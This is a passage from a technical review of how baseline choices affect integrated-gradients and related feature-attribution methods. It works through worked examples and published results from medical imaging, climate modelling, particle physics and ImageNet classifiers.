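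The main results are for a row in which every feature is zero. A zero baseline is identical to this input, so every attribution score must be zero. The paper defines its black and white baselines as the smallest and largest values in the input, so both would also be zero here. The choice of row therefore guarantees that these three baselines fail. The paper reports consistent results for other rows, which makes the comparison more convincing. However, its revised deletion test replaces deleted features with the paper's own baseline, so it has the same circularity as the original test.

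The contrast detector shows how much depends on the answer key. For the image (0, 1), different definitions of importance give different correct answers:

| Definition of a pixel's importance | Correct scores | What matches them |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when the pixel turns black | (0, 1) | Black baseline |
| Drop in output when the pixel turns white | (1, 0) | White baseline |
| Drop in output when the pixel takes the opposite colour | (1, 1) | Maximum-distance baseline; mid-grey gives the same proportions |
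| Slope at the image | (−1, 1) | Plain gradient |

The third definition can be used to find the pixels that black and white baselines miss. If the training images contain every combination of black and white pixels, the altered images also resemble those the model was trained on. In a similar test with photographs, researchers could insert the same object in several colours, make the colour informative, and confirm that the network's output changes with it. But with more than two colours, they would have to specify how often each one replaces the original. For a linear model, the average replacement colour again determines which baseline scores best.

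## Is dependence on the baseline an error or part of the question?

Black and white baselines produce opposite maps for the contrast detector, yet each map is correct under one definition of importance. This suggests defending static baselines on the grounds that every attribution explains why the model gave this output rather than its output at the baseline, so a different baseline should give a different attribution. Completeness supports this contrastive reading because the scores add up to the difference F(x) − F(x′).

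### Rather than what?

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, develop the idea for Shapley values. Like the Shapley–Shubik method, these average each feature's effect over all feature orderings. They argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose the references. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the useful references are essays that got an A−, not every essay. The idea comes from research on how people explain things to each other. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a review by Miller, who found that everyday explanations take the form "Why P rather than Q?"

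In one of Merrick and Taly's examples, a lending model gave a rejected, high-income applicant a default score of 0.28. When the applicant was compared with all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. When the same model was used to compare the same applicant with accepted applications only, these features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, together about 30 per cent of the gap between the applicant's default score and the average for accepted applications.

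Attributions depend on the baseline in linear models too. In a linear model without a constant term, people usually say that feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline* that this is correct only when the baseline is zero. For any baseline x′, the contribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so they conclude that the need for a baseline comes from the task of attribution, not from the model.

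### Absence in cost sharing and in images

Integrated gradients has the same formula as Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, a method from economics for dividing the cost of a project among the people who use it. In cost sharing, the inputs are the participants' demands, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that the baseline is always zero.

Suppose two departments share a service that costs (q₁ + q₂)², where q₁ and q₂ are their demands. If the demands are 1 and 3, the cost is 16. When both demands are scaled down to a fraction α, one more unit costs 2α × 4 = 8α, which averages 4 between α = 0 and α = 1. Each department pays this average for every unit it demands, so they pay 4 and 12. A department with no demand pays nothing, which is fair.

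Zero demand has a clear meaning here because the service can run without that department. The intermediate points make sense too, since halving every demand describes a smaller version of the same service. A pixel can't be left out of an image. As *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains, participants in a game can be in or out of a coalition, but a network needs a value for every feature. When the baseline is black, the rule that charges an absent department nothing also gives a black pixel zero attribution, even though the pixel is still part of the image.

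Sturmfels and colleagues illustrate the problem with a patient whose blood sugar is zero, which would be fatal. Suppose a model's risk score is 1 at a reading of 0, falls steadily to 0 at a reading of 70, and stays at 0 above that, including at a normal reading of 90.

| Reading | Risk score | Attribution from a baseline of 0 | Attribution from a baseline of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
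| 35 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With a baseline of 0, the fatal reading gets no importance, and a dangerously low reading of 35 appears to protect the patient. Both columns satisfy completeness. The first column correctly explains how each patient differs from one with no blood sugar, but a doctor would want to know how the patient differs from a healthy one.

### Four baselines for one temperature map

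In geoscience, researchers can express a scientific question through their choice of baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a small network on climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. The network takes a map of one year's temperatures and predicts the global average temperature across all the simulations. Averaging across simulations filters out natural variation such as El Niño. For one simulated map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C, and the researchers explained this prediction relative to four baselines.

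| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Change to explain | Main regions in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Most of the area between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

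Attribution with the second baseline identifies the regions that led the network to predict a warmer world in 2022 than in the late nineteenth century, while the third baseline gives the regions that made 2022 look cooler than 2025. The two maps differ because they explain different comparisons, so the difference doesn't mean that either is faulty.

Mamalakis and colleagues judged the maps by whether they made physical sense, without a numerical test. They also ran Deep SHAP, an approximate Shapley method, and for each baseline it gave almost the same map as their first method. The effect of the baseline is therefore probably not a quirk of one method, but they suggest that the two methods agree because the network is simple and the task is nearly linear.

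Their interpretation of the zero baseline also shows how easily a reader can conclude more from the scores than the question allows. They take the strong tropical scores as a sign that the network has learned about heat from sunlight and the greenhouse effect. But with this baseline, the difference factor is the local temperature in degrees Celsius. Even if the network gave every place equal weight, a location at 27°C would score 27 times as much as one at 1°C. The zero baseline also depends on the unit, because zero kelvin is −273.15°C.

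An average baseline may describe a state that never occurs. For example, a variable that is always close to −1 or 1 can have an average of 0. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* accepts that an explicit baseline makes the question clear, but warns that an unrealistic mean state can cause problems for a model trained on realistic ones. It suggests a seasonal average, a reference forecast or another simulation instead.

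That paper tests attributions on the Lorenz-63 system, whose equations are known. It computes reference scores by applying the same attribution formulas to exact gradients from the equations instead of the network's gradients. When the network's scores and the reference scores used the same formula, their magnitudes generally had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. When one used integrated gradients and the other used gradient times input, the correlations fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. These results support the view that methods can give different results because they answer different questions. They don't show that the mean state is a good baseline, since both sets of scores use it.

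### A baseline made of background events

In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network to separate simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark from ten types of ordinary (background) collision. They argue that a vector of zeros isn't neutral for these data because some features can't be zero, an angle of zero is a specific direction, and the whole vector generally doesn't describe a possible collision.

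The physicists compared attributions from the zero baseline with an average of attributions from 200 background events, 20 of each type. A second version of the average weighted each type by how often it occurs. With the zero baseline, neither the momentum of the lepton (an electron or a similar particle) nor the missing energy was in the top ranks, although the physicists expected both to be high for the new quark.

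The main test was to retrain the network on only the highest-ranked features. Both averaged baselines gave higher accuracy than the zero baseline until the network had about 15 features. Their top-ranked features were therefore more useful, though not necessarily the ones the original network used.

The test also suits the averaged baselines. In a linear model, the average score of feature i over the signal events is

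wᵢ × (its mean in signal events − its mean in background events)

A baseline of background events therefore favours features that differ between the two groups, which are the ones a retrained classifier needs. With a zero baseline, the score is wᵢ times the signal mean, so a feature can rank highly just because its values are large.

The unweighted average ranked the masses of some particle jets in the top five, although these masses separate the groups poorly. The weighted average ranked them much lower. The two averages suit different questions, because the unweighted one compares the signal with an equal mix of backgrounds and the weighted one compares it with the mix that the collider produces. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) makes a similar choice in pathology by comparing tumour slides with tissue from non-tumour slides.

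Averaging can also hide important features. In a bicycle-rental model that Merrick and Taly studied, the hour of day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals out of a prediction of 210, but it had the largest attribution in more than 60 per cent of the individual comparisons. The hour raised the prediction relative to some references and lowered it relative to others, so the scores cancelled.

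### Does a static baseline add a bias?

Choi and colleagues consider these differences harmful because they regard the biases of static baselines as "not present in the original model's decision rule". They want a baseline that reflects only the model's own biases.

Choi and colleagues are right that a map can contain a preference that the model lacks, as the contrast detector's map from a black baseline does, but this doesn't show that a better baseline could remove every outside assumption. The linear formula wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) contains the baseline value x′ᵢ whatever the model is. Their own baseline depends on how far from the image the user allows it to be. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions. The plain gradient needs no baseline, but it measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, which is a different question.

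The contrastive reading has the opposite problem, because it can be used to defend almost any attribution map. Merrick and Taly explained why an income model gave a well-educated person a low score, using references drawn uniformly from each feature's full range. Capital gains received −0.79, nearly all the attribution, although this person and over 90 per cent of people in the data had none. Almost every reference, however, did have capital gains. The attribution correctly explains how this person differs from those references, but nobody had asked for that comparison.

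Mamalakis and colleagues limit their defence to regression, where the output is a quantity. They say a classifier needs only one uninformative baseline because its classes already supply the contrast. But explaining "dog rather than cat" means comparing two outputs for the same image, while using a baseline means comparing that image with a second one. The user still has to choose the second image after choosing the classes. For the contrast detector, black, white and grey baselines are all uninformative but produce different attributions.

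### A criterion for distortion

Both positions are partly right. The baseline defines the question that an attribution map answers, and it distorts when someone reads the map as the answer to a different question. The same map can therefore mislead for one purpose even if it is accurate for another.

| Baseline | Question it defines | Reading that would distort |
|---|---|---|
| Black | What do the photograph's non-black values add to a black image? | The model ignores the whale's black skin |
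| Blurred copy | What does the lost detail add to a soft image? | The model ignores the lemon's yellow colour |
| Blood sugar of 0 | Why does the risk differ from that at a reading of 0? | Blood sugar doesn't explain this patient's danger |
| Average of 1850–1880 | Why is the prediction higher than for that period? | The Arctic has hardly warmed |

The last interpretation is wrong because high latitudes warmed strongly in the simulations. The network gave them little weight, possibly because their temperatures vary too much from year to year to be a reliable indicator.

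The criterion also applies to the 2017 paper's advice that users can ignore a baseline with a near-zero score. Each pixel's share still depends on that baseline, so readers who ignore it may mistake a comparison with a black image for a full account of what the model used.

Many differences between attribution maps are consistent once the question behind each map is stated. With a black baseline, the question is how the model's output changes from its output on a black image, so black pixels correctly get no credit. An array of zeros can mean black in one encoding and white in another, so using it as the baseline in both defines two different questions. But a user who wants to know whether the model used a dark object still has to change the black baseline.

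### Errors that remain when the question is clear

Some gradients from late in the path contribute to a correct attribution. In the earlier model with cancelling gradients, integrated gradients gave the two pixels scores of 2 and −1, although the output was flat over the second half of the path. Changing only the first pixel from its baseline value to its actual value raises the output from 0 to 2.5, while changing only the second lowers it from 0 to −0.5. Averaging each pixel's effect over the two orders in which the pixels can be changed also gives 2 and −1, so the opposite signs describe a real difference between the pixels.

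Other late gradients depend only on the route between the two images. Consider

F(x) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 4(x₁ − x₂) × T(x₁ + x₂)

where T(s) rises from 0 at s = 1 to 1 at s = 1.5, falls back to 0 at s = 2, and is 0 everywhere else. The baseline is (0, 0) and the image is (1, 1). The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 if either pixel, or both, has its actual value. The pixels are interchangeable in this comparison, and averaging over both orders gives each of them 0.5.

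On the straight path, x₁ equals x₂, so the second term is zero and the output stops changing at the halfway point. But the second term's gradients are +4T for the first pixel and −4T for the second, which average +1 and −1 over the path. Integrated gradients therefore gives the pixels scores of 1.5 and −0.5. The difference between the scores comes entirely from how the model behaves at intermediate brightness levels, and rewording the question about the two endpoints can't remove it.

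A real network can have many such slopes. They may contribute to the less faithful late maps that Miglani and colleagues found, but those tests can't separate these slopes from late gradients that reflect real effects.

Off-distribution behaviour can also mislead someone who has chosen the baseline carefully, as in the earlier example of two networks that agree on every real image but receive different maps. A realistic baseline may not prevent this, because the straight path between two realistic inputs can pass through unrealistic ones. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, researchers have not yet quantified how much this distorts attributions in realistic Earth system models, though early experiments on synthetic data suggest the effect is significant.

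## What can replace a static baseline, and what does each replacement assume?

Researchers have proposed baselines built from the training data, the image being explained, a contrasting case or the trained model. Most of these fix at least one problem with a black baseline image, but with all of them the attribution map still depends on the user's choice of data, contrast or distance between baseline and image.

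### Baselines from the training data

Erion and colleagues define the expected gradients score for pixel i as

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

where E is the average over baselines x′ drawn from the training data and positions α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Drawing both at random keeps the cost down. Running integrated gradients from 100 baselines with 50 steps each takes 5,000 gradients, while 100 random draws take 100. The price is sampling noise, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws. Erion and colleagues used 100 draws for their maps of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

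In a linear model, the gradient is always wᵢ, so the average is easy to work out:

EGᵢ(x) = E[wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)] = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the average training value of pixel i. Integrated gradients gives the same score when its baseline is the mean image. A pixel at its average value therefore still scores zero, however large its coefficient is.

This doesn't always happen with a nonlinear model. Suppose F(x) = x², half the training values are −1 and half are 1, and the input is 0. The mean is also 0, so a mean baseline gives a score of 0. Expected gradients uses −1 and 1 as baselines and gives a score of −1, which is correct because the output is 0 at this input and 1 at both baselines.

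The result also depends on which training images the user includes, because the scores add up to F(x) minus the average output for the baselines. Suppose the model outputs 1 for images that show a tumour and 0 for the rest, and half the training images show one. For a new image of a tumour, the scores add up to only 0.5, because half the baselines already contain the tumour that the map is supposed to explain.

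Erion and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with correlated features, where it beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures. The margins were small, for instance 3.731 against 3.667. They report a p-value of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because their test treats the 18 measures as independent, when they are variations on one procedure. Some of the measures also replace removed features with average or resampled values, which resemble the method's own baselines.

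Drawing training images doesn't involve the model, so expected gradients is still static in Choi and colleagues' sense.

### A baseline from the image itself

The maximum-distance baseline moves every pixel value to the farther end of its range, so the difference factor is always at least half the range in size. No colour therefore disappears from the map, which is why both pixels of the contrast detector scored 1 with this baseline.

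However, this baseline keeps a lot of information about the image. A black-and-white drawing becomes its own negative, with every outline in place, and a network that recognises shapes may recognise the negative too. For the image (0, 1), the baseline is (1, 0). The contrast detector outputs −1 for this baseline, which is strong evidence in the opposite direction rather than no evidence.

The rule also creates a jump at mid-grey. A value of 0.49 gets a baseline of 1, while a value of 0.51 gets a baseline of 0. If the model's coefficient for the pixel is 1, the score goes from −0.51 to 0.51, although the two greys look the same.

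### Baselines from the opposite class

For some tasks, the absence of a feature has a natural meaning. A pathologist looking for a tumour wants to know how the tissue differs from tissue without one, so *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* builds its baseline from slides of the opposite class.

A pathology slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into patches and an encoder turns each patch into an embedding. The baseline replaces these embeddings with others from 30 slides of the opposite class. The paper rejects a vector of zeros because it may have an unintended meaning in the embedding space. It also rejects the dataset mean, which tends to favour the dominant class, and random patches, which may come from the same class as the slide.

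The choice assumes that the opposite class is the right contrast. The opposite class is clear for tumour and non-tumour tissue, but one of the paper's datasets has three subtypes of kidney cancer, so each subtype has two possible opposites. The patches also aren't naturally paired, so the difference factor compares a patch with one from another patient's slide, which may show a different kind of tissue for reasons unrelated to cancer.

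The paper's tests don't measure how much the baseline helps, because they use the same baseline for every version of integrated gradients. On breast cancer slides with CLAM, a common slide classifier, integrated gradients scored 0.891 on a test that gradually restores the highest-ranked patches. The plain gradient, which has no baseline, scored 0.893. The paper's own method scored 0.950, but instead of a class score, it differentiates the squared distance between the model's logits on the path and at the baseline. The test also starts from opposite-class patches, which resemble the baseline.

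### A healthy version of the same patient

A baseline image from another patient differs from the image being explained in anatomy as well as disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a generated healthy version of the same image, called a counterfactual, as the baseline. This baseline is meant to have a near-neutral score for the disease, look like a plausible medical image and stay close to the original.

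In the earlier example, a black baseline gave a dark skin lesion with the value 0.1 an eighth of the weight of the surrounding skin, which had the value 0.8. If the baseline were instead a healthy version of the same image, the lesion area would have the value 0.8 in the baseline. The difference factor would then be −0.7 for the lesion and 0 for the surrounding skin, so all the attribution would go to the lesion.

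Geiger and colleagues prove two propositions about such baselines. The first concerns a perfect counterfactual, which differs from the image only in a set S of diseased pixels. Integrated gradients gives every pixel outside S a score of zero, and the scores inside S add up to the whole change in output. Both results follow from the difference factor and completeness. The difference factor leaves a black beetle out of the attribution map when the baseline is black, but here it leaves out healthy tissue.

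The second proposition covers imperfect counterfactuals. Let c be the perfect counterfactual and b the baseline actually used. Then

‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; c)‖ ≤ (L‖x − c‖/2 + G) × ‖b − c‖

where L limits how fast the gradient can change, G is the largest gradient of any pixel on the paths, and ‖ ‖ is ordinary distance. To derive it, compare the two paths at the same position α. The points are (1 − α)‖b − c‖ apart, so their gradients differ by at most L(1 − α)‖b − c‖. Averaging over α gives L‖b − c‖/2, which the difference factor x − c then multiplies. The G term comes from the error in the difference factor itself.

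This is an upper limit on the error, so a closer baseline doesn't always give a better map. For the model F(x) = x₁ and the image (1, 0), the perfect counterfactual (0, 0) gives x₁ a score of 1. The baseline (0.1, 0) is 0.1 away from the perfect one and gives 0.9. The baseline (0, 0.5) is five times as far away but gives 1, because the model ignores x₂.

The perfect counterfactual of a real patient is unavailable, so the map depends on a generative model. Geiger and colleagues tried two. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a short code and adjusts the code for up to 50 steps, stopping early if the classifier becomes 99 per cent confident that the decoded image is healthy. It then decodes the final code. A diffusion model adds noise to the image, then removes it while steering towards the healthy class, without using the classifier.

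Both were tested on pressure recordings from the oesophagus, chest X-rays of collapsed lungs and brain scans with tumours. The table shows the share of the attribution that fell outside the area doctors marked, so lower is better.

| Baseline | Pressure recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
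| 50 healthy training images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Healthy version, VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Healthy version, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The advantage is largest for the pressure recordings, where disease can appear as missing pressure and so match a baseline of zeros. It is small for the brain scans, where tumours are mostly bright. Baselines from other healthy patients do much worse on these scans, which supports using a version of the same patient. But even the best baseline puts at least 60 per cent of the attribution outside the marked area.

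The quality of the generated images also varies. Geiger and colleagues measured how far each group of images was from real healthy ones in the classifier's internal representation. For brain scans, the distance was 1,240 for diseased images and 291 for the VAE's healthy versions. For chest X-rays, it fell only from 414 to 388, so the classifier still represented those "healthy" versions much as it did diseased images.

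Human annotations, such as a doctor's marking, also can't show what the network uses. Suppose a model's output is 0.2 for a lesion plus 0.8 for a hospital's label in the corner of the image. If the baseline is a generated healthy version that removes the lesion but keeps the label, the lesion gets 0.2 and the label gets 0. The map matches the doctor's marking but misses the feature that contributes most to the output. Checking the model's output at the baseline would reveal the problem, because it is still 0.8. The label gets its 0.8 only if the generator removes it too.

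Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may use information outside the marked areas. In their deletion tests, a map restricted to the marked area didn't consistently score well, and they decided not to use those tests as a measure of medical relevance. Their results therefore support the claim that counterfactual baselines give more focused maps, but they are weaker evidence that those maps are more faithful.

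The method also needs a separate model for each kind of image. On one graphics processor, training took 28 to 65 minutes for the VAE and 11 to 41 hours for the diffusion model. Generating each healthy version then took at most about 2.5 seconds on average. Outside medicine, it is often unclear what to generate because a photograph of a boat, for example, has no healthy version.

### Baselines where the model has no preference

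A baseline can also come from the model being explained. One example is the maximum-entropy baseline, an input chosen to make the predicted class probabilities as even as possible. With two classes, it lies on the decision boundary.

Usually more than one image produces an even prediction. With 1,000 classes, making all the logits equal imposes 999 conditions on 150,528 pixel values, which can leave the image free to vary in about 149,500 dimensions. The contrast detector outputs 0 for every uniform image, yet black, white and grey baselines each produced a different attribution map. The user therefore needs another rule to choose among the neutral inputs, and that rule adds another assumption.

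Morasso and colleagues choose the boundary point closest to the input, provided that it lies within the data. Their search starts from a sample and moves it towards a randomly chosen example of the class that currently has the lower predicted probability. The step is larger when the prediction is farther from 0.5, and the search repeats until the prediction reaches 0.5. The user runs the search many times and takes the boundary point nearest to the input.

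They prefer the nearest point because a longer path can cross the boundary several times and mix gradients from different parts of the boundary. In their examples, the nearest point gave only positive scores, while more distant points gave both positive and negative scores.

A linear model shows where the positive scores come from. Let F(x) = w·x + b, with the boundary at F = 0. The shortest way to the boundary follows the weights, so the difference factor is wᵢF(x)/‖w‖². Multiplying by the gradient wᵢ gives

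IGᵢ(x) = wᵢ² × F(x)/‖w‖²

The scores contain squared weights, so none of them can be negative when the output is positive. They also no longer depend on the input's individual values. With F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, the inputs (5/3, 0) and (0, 5/4) both have an output of 5 and get the scores (1.8, 3.2). If zero means absence, x₁ accounts for the whole output in the first case and x₂ in the second. Using the nearest boundary point removes the bias against particular colours, but also removes information about which feature made this input unusual. Looking at the difference factor and the average gradient separately recovers the direction of each change but not this information.

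The search has so far run only on synthetic data with two classes, including simple brain-shaped images with 5,290 pixels. Photographs would be harder because each step mixes the current point with a training example, so the result is a blend of several images and may look nothing like a real photograph. The proof that the search stops only at the boundary doesn't cover an optional setting that shrinks the steps over time, which can make them negligible before the search reaches the boundary.

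### The unlearning-based baseline

Choi and colleagues also use the model to define absence, but they do so through unlearning. They adjust a copy of the network so that it slightly unlearns the image, then look for a nearby image on which the original network's output matches the adjusted copy's output on the original image.

To produce the altered copy, it takes one step in the direction that increases the loss (the training error) on this image fastest:

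θ̂ = θ + η × ∇L/‖∇L‖

Here θ is the network's weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights, and η is the length of the step. The method then searches for a small change δ that makes the original network's output for x + δ match the altered network's output for x. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. After each update to δ, it rescales δ to a fixed length ε. The baseline is x′ = x + δ, which ordinary integrated gradients then uses to compute the attributions.

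The search matches the probabilities of all the classes, not just the one being explained. Choi and colleagues show why with a small model made of three bell curves. Several inputs can produce the right value for one class, but at some of them that value comes from a different curve.

The default settings are η = 1, ten search steps of size 0.1, a distance of ε = 0.25 and 15 integration steps. That takes about 26 gradient calculations per image: one for the weights, ten for the search and 15 for the path.

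The baselines look almost exactly like the photographs because the distance between them is tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean distance of 0.25 spread evenly over 150,528 values changes each one by about 0.0006, or a sixth of one brightness level on the 0-to-255 scale. A black baseline would be about 195 away from an image with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.225.

### How faithful are its maps?

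Choi and colleagues compared their method with six others on ImageNet. One of their tests, MuFidelity, replaces random sets of a quarter of the pixels and measures how well the pixels' total attribution score predicts the change in the model's confidence. They also ran the insertion test on 10,000 images. Higher scores are better on both tests. The best rival in the table is whichever of the six scored highest. Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) follows the path of an adversarial attack.

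| Network | MuFidelity: unlearning | Integrated gradients | Best rival | Insertion: unlearning | Integrated gradients | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 (AGI) | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.56 (AGI) |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 (AGI) | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.51 (blur path) |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.18 (guided path) | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.56 (guided path) |
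| VGG-16 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.14 (AGI) | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.47 (AGI) |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 (AGI) | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.59 (blur path) |
| Swin-T | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.13 (AGI) | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.63 (blur path) |

The unlearning-based method scores highest on the insertion test for all six networks. On MuFidelity, it clearly leads on three networks, ties with AGI on two (to two decimal places), and loses on ConvNeXt-Tiny to both the guided path and AGI, which scored 0.17. The MuFidelity correlations are all low, and they are absolute values, so a map that gets the direction of every effect wrong would score as well as one that gets every direction right.

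Using 15 integration steps favours the unlearning-based method. In Choi and colleagues' examples, its path is so short that one step gives a stable map, whereas longer paths usually need more than 15 steps. Repeating the comparison with 300 steps for the longer paths would show how much of the method's lead comes from numerical error. The insertion scores also depend on the filler, which Choi and colleagues describe only as a "featureless baseline".

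A preliminary test on language models has a similar problem. It compares a quick gradient-based estimate of each internal activation's effect with the effect measured by replacing that activation. For Llama-3.2-1B, the distance between the estimated and measured effects was 5.25 with the unlearning-based baseline and 10.17 with a random one. But a baseline close to the input makes both effects smaller, which reduces the distance even if the estimates are no more accurate. Dividing by the size of the measured effects would correct for this.

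### Does unlearning remove outside assumptions?

Choi and colleagues claim that their method eliminates "all external assumptions except for the model's own predictive bias". This is hard to accept because the user decides how much the network forgets and how far the baseline lies from the image. Using ordinary distance also assumes that a change of 0.01 is equally large in every pixel.

The choice of distance affects the map in a way that the paper doesn't discuss. The following is an inference from the algorithm. Let g be the gradient of the class probability at the image. If the search moves directly against this gradient, then δ = −εg/‖g‖. On such a short path the gradient may hardly change, and the score becomes

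(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × gᵢ = ε × gᵢ²/‖g‖

The map would then be close to the squared gradient at the image, much like the map from the nearest boundary point. This holds even if the size of the gradient changes along the path, as long as its direction stays the same.

A search that begins at the image itself starts out directly against the gradient when the altered network takes probability away from the class and divides it among the other classes in proportion to what they already had. This is always true with two classes, but with 1,000 the altered network may favour a few of the other classes, which would send the search in a different direction. In Choi and colleagues' robustness tests, their maps withstood attacks much better than plain gradient maps did, so the two may differ in practice, although squaring removes the signs and could explain part of that gap. Comparing their maps with squared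 gradients on the same photographs would show how similar they are.

If the approximation holds, the method gives both pixels about 0.18 for the contrast detector and the image (0, 1), so it no longer misses the dark pixel. But it gives x no credit for the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, because every baseline within 0.25 of the input lies in the flat region.

The scores would also depend on how the image is encoded. Suppose a pipeline doubles the second pixel's value, so that the contrast detector becomes z₂/2 − z₁. The model and the picture are the same, but the squared gradients are now 1 and 1/4, so the first pixel gets four times as much credit as the second. With integrated gradients, rescaling the baseline along with the data removes this effect. The effect matters more for tables that mix units such as years and dollars than for ImageNet pipelines, whose three colour channels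 have similar scales.

Even the forgetting step depends on the network's weights as well as the function it computes. In a network that computes a × b × x, the weights (2, 2) and (4, 1) both give an output of 4 at x = 1. After one unlearning step of length 1, the outputs are 1.67 and 0.11. With several classes, such differences could send the search in different directions, so two networks with identical outputs could get different maps, which would violate the 2017 paper's requirement.

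The unlearning-based map explains only why the model is more confident about this photograph than about an almost identical one, which is narrower than its name suggests. The map can help someone studying which tiny changes would fool the model, but it doesn't show how the model's output would change if the boat were missing.

### Should the output at the baseline be lower?

Akhtar and Jalwana also want a baseline near the image, but they want the model's output for the baseline to match its output for the image. Choi and colleagues cite their work in support of nearby baselines, yet require the model's output to be lower for the baseline than for the image.

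The two requirements produce very different scores. For F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and a baseline 0.25 away from the image, moving in the direction of steepest descent leads to a baseline for which ordinary integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 0.45 and x₂ a score of 0.80. These add up to the change in output of 1.25. If the baseline has to keep the output the same, it lies at right angles to the gradient, and the scores are 0.60 and −0.60, or −0.60 and 0.60 if it is on the other side of the image.

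If a baseline produces the same output as the input, completeness requires the scores to add up to zero, so they can't describe shares of the output. A nearby baseline can keep the path within one linear region, but the gradients there are already known, and the baseline adds only a multiplier. Akhtar and Jalwana also filter the gradients, so their final map may differ from these scores. The example shows only that matching the output isn't enough to determine a sensible map.

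### Changing the space or the path

FRInGe (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses a prediction as its reference instead of an image, so nobody has to decide which colour means "nothing". But the method still has to compute pixel gradients at an image, so it needs a rule that connects predictions to images, and that rule affects the attribution map.

Spectral Integrated Gradients keeps an ordinary baseline but adds coarse structure before fine detail. As with the blur path, this order doesn't affect the attributions in a linear model, so with a black baseline the contrast detector's dark pixel still receives zero attribution.

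In a nonlinear model, the order can bring a hidden pixel back. Suppose the contrast detector responds only to differences greater than 0.2:

F(x) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.2)

The straight path from black to (0, 1) gives the scores (0, 0.8). A simple coarse-to-fine path first raises both pixels to their average, 0.5, and then separates them. The output stays at 0 while the pixels are equal and rises only as they move apart, so each pixel gets 0.4. This may help explain why the spectral method did well from a zero baseline in its own tests. The method assumes that coarse structure should come first, which suits objects with clear shapes better than textures that the network recognises from fine detail alone.

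| Method | What it assumes | Cost | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | Training images represent absence | One gradient per draw, often 100 or more | In a linear model, average-valued pixels score zero |
| Maximum distance | The far end of the range represents absence | Same as integrated gradients | Outlines remain, and scores can jump at mid-grey |
| Opposite class | The chosen class is the right contrast | A set of reference images | Unrelated differences between cases can enter the map |
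| Healthy counterfactual | The generator knows what a healthy version looks like | Training a generator, then up to about 2.5 seconds per baseline | Evidence that the generator leaves in place gets no credit |
| Maximum entropy | An even prediction means no information | A search for a neutral input | Many different inputs can qualify |
| Nearest decision boundary | The closest tie is the right comparison | Repeated searches using the model | In a linear model, the input's individual values don't affect how credit is divided |
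| Unlearning-based | A nearby image can represent a forgotten one | About 26 gradient calculations | Saturation can return, and maps may resemble squared gradients |
| Akhtar and Jalwana's baseline | The baseline should be close and have the same output | A search for nearby inputs | Unfiltered scores add up to zero |
| FRInGe | A prediction can define the reference | Extra work to connect predictions to images | Many images can give the same prediction |
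| Spectral Integrated Gradients | Coarse structure should come before detail | Gradients along a different path | In a linear model, the baseline's colour stays hidden |
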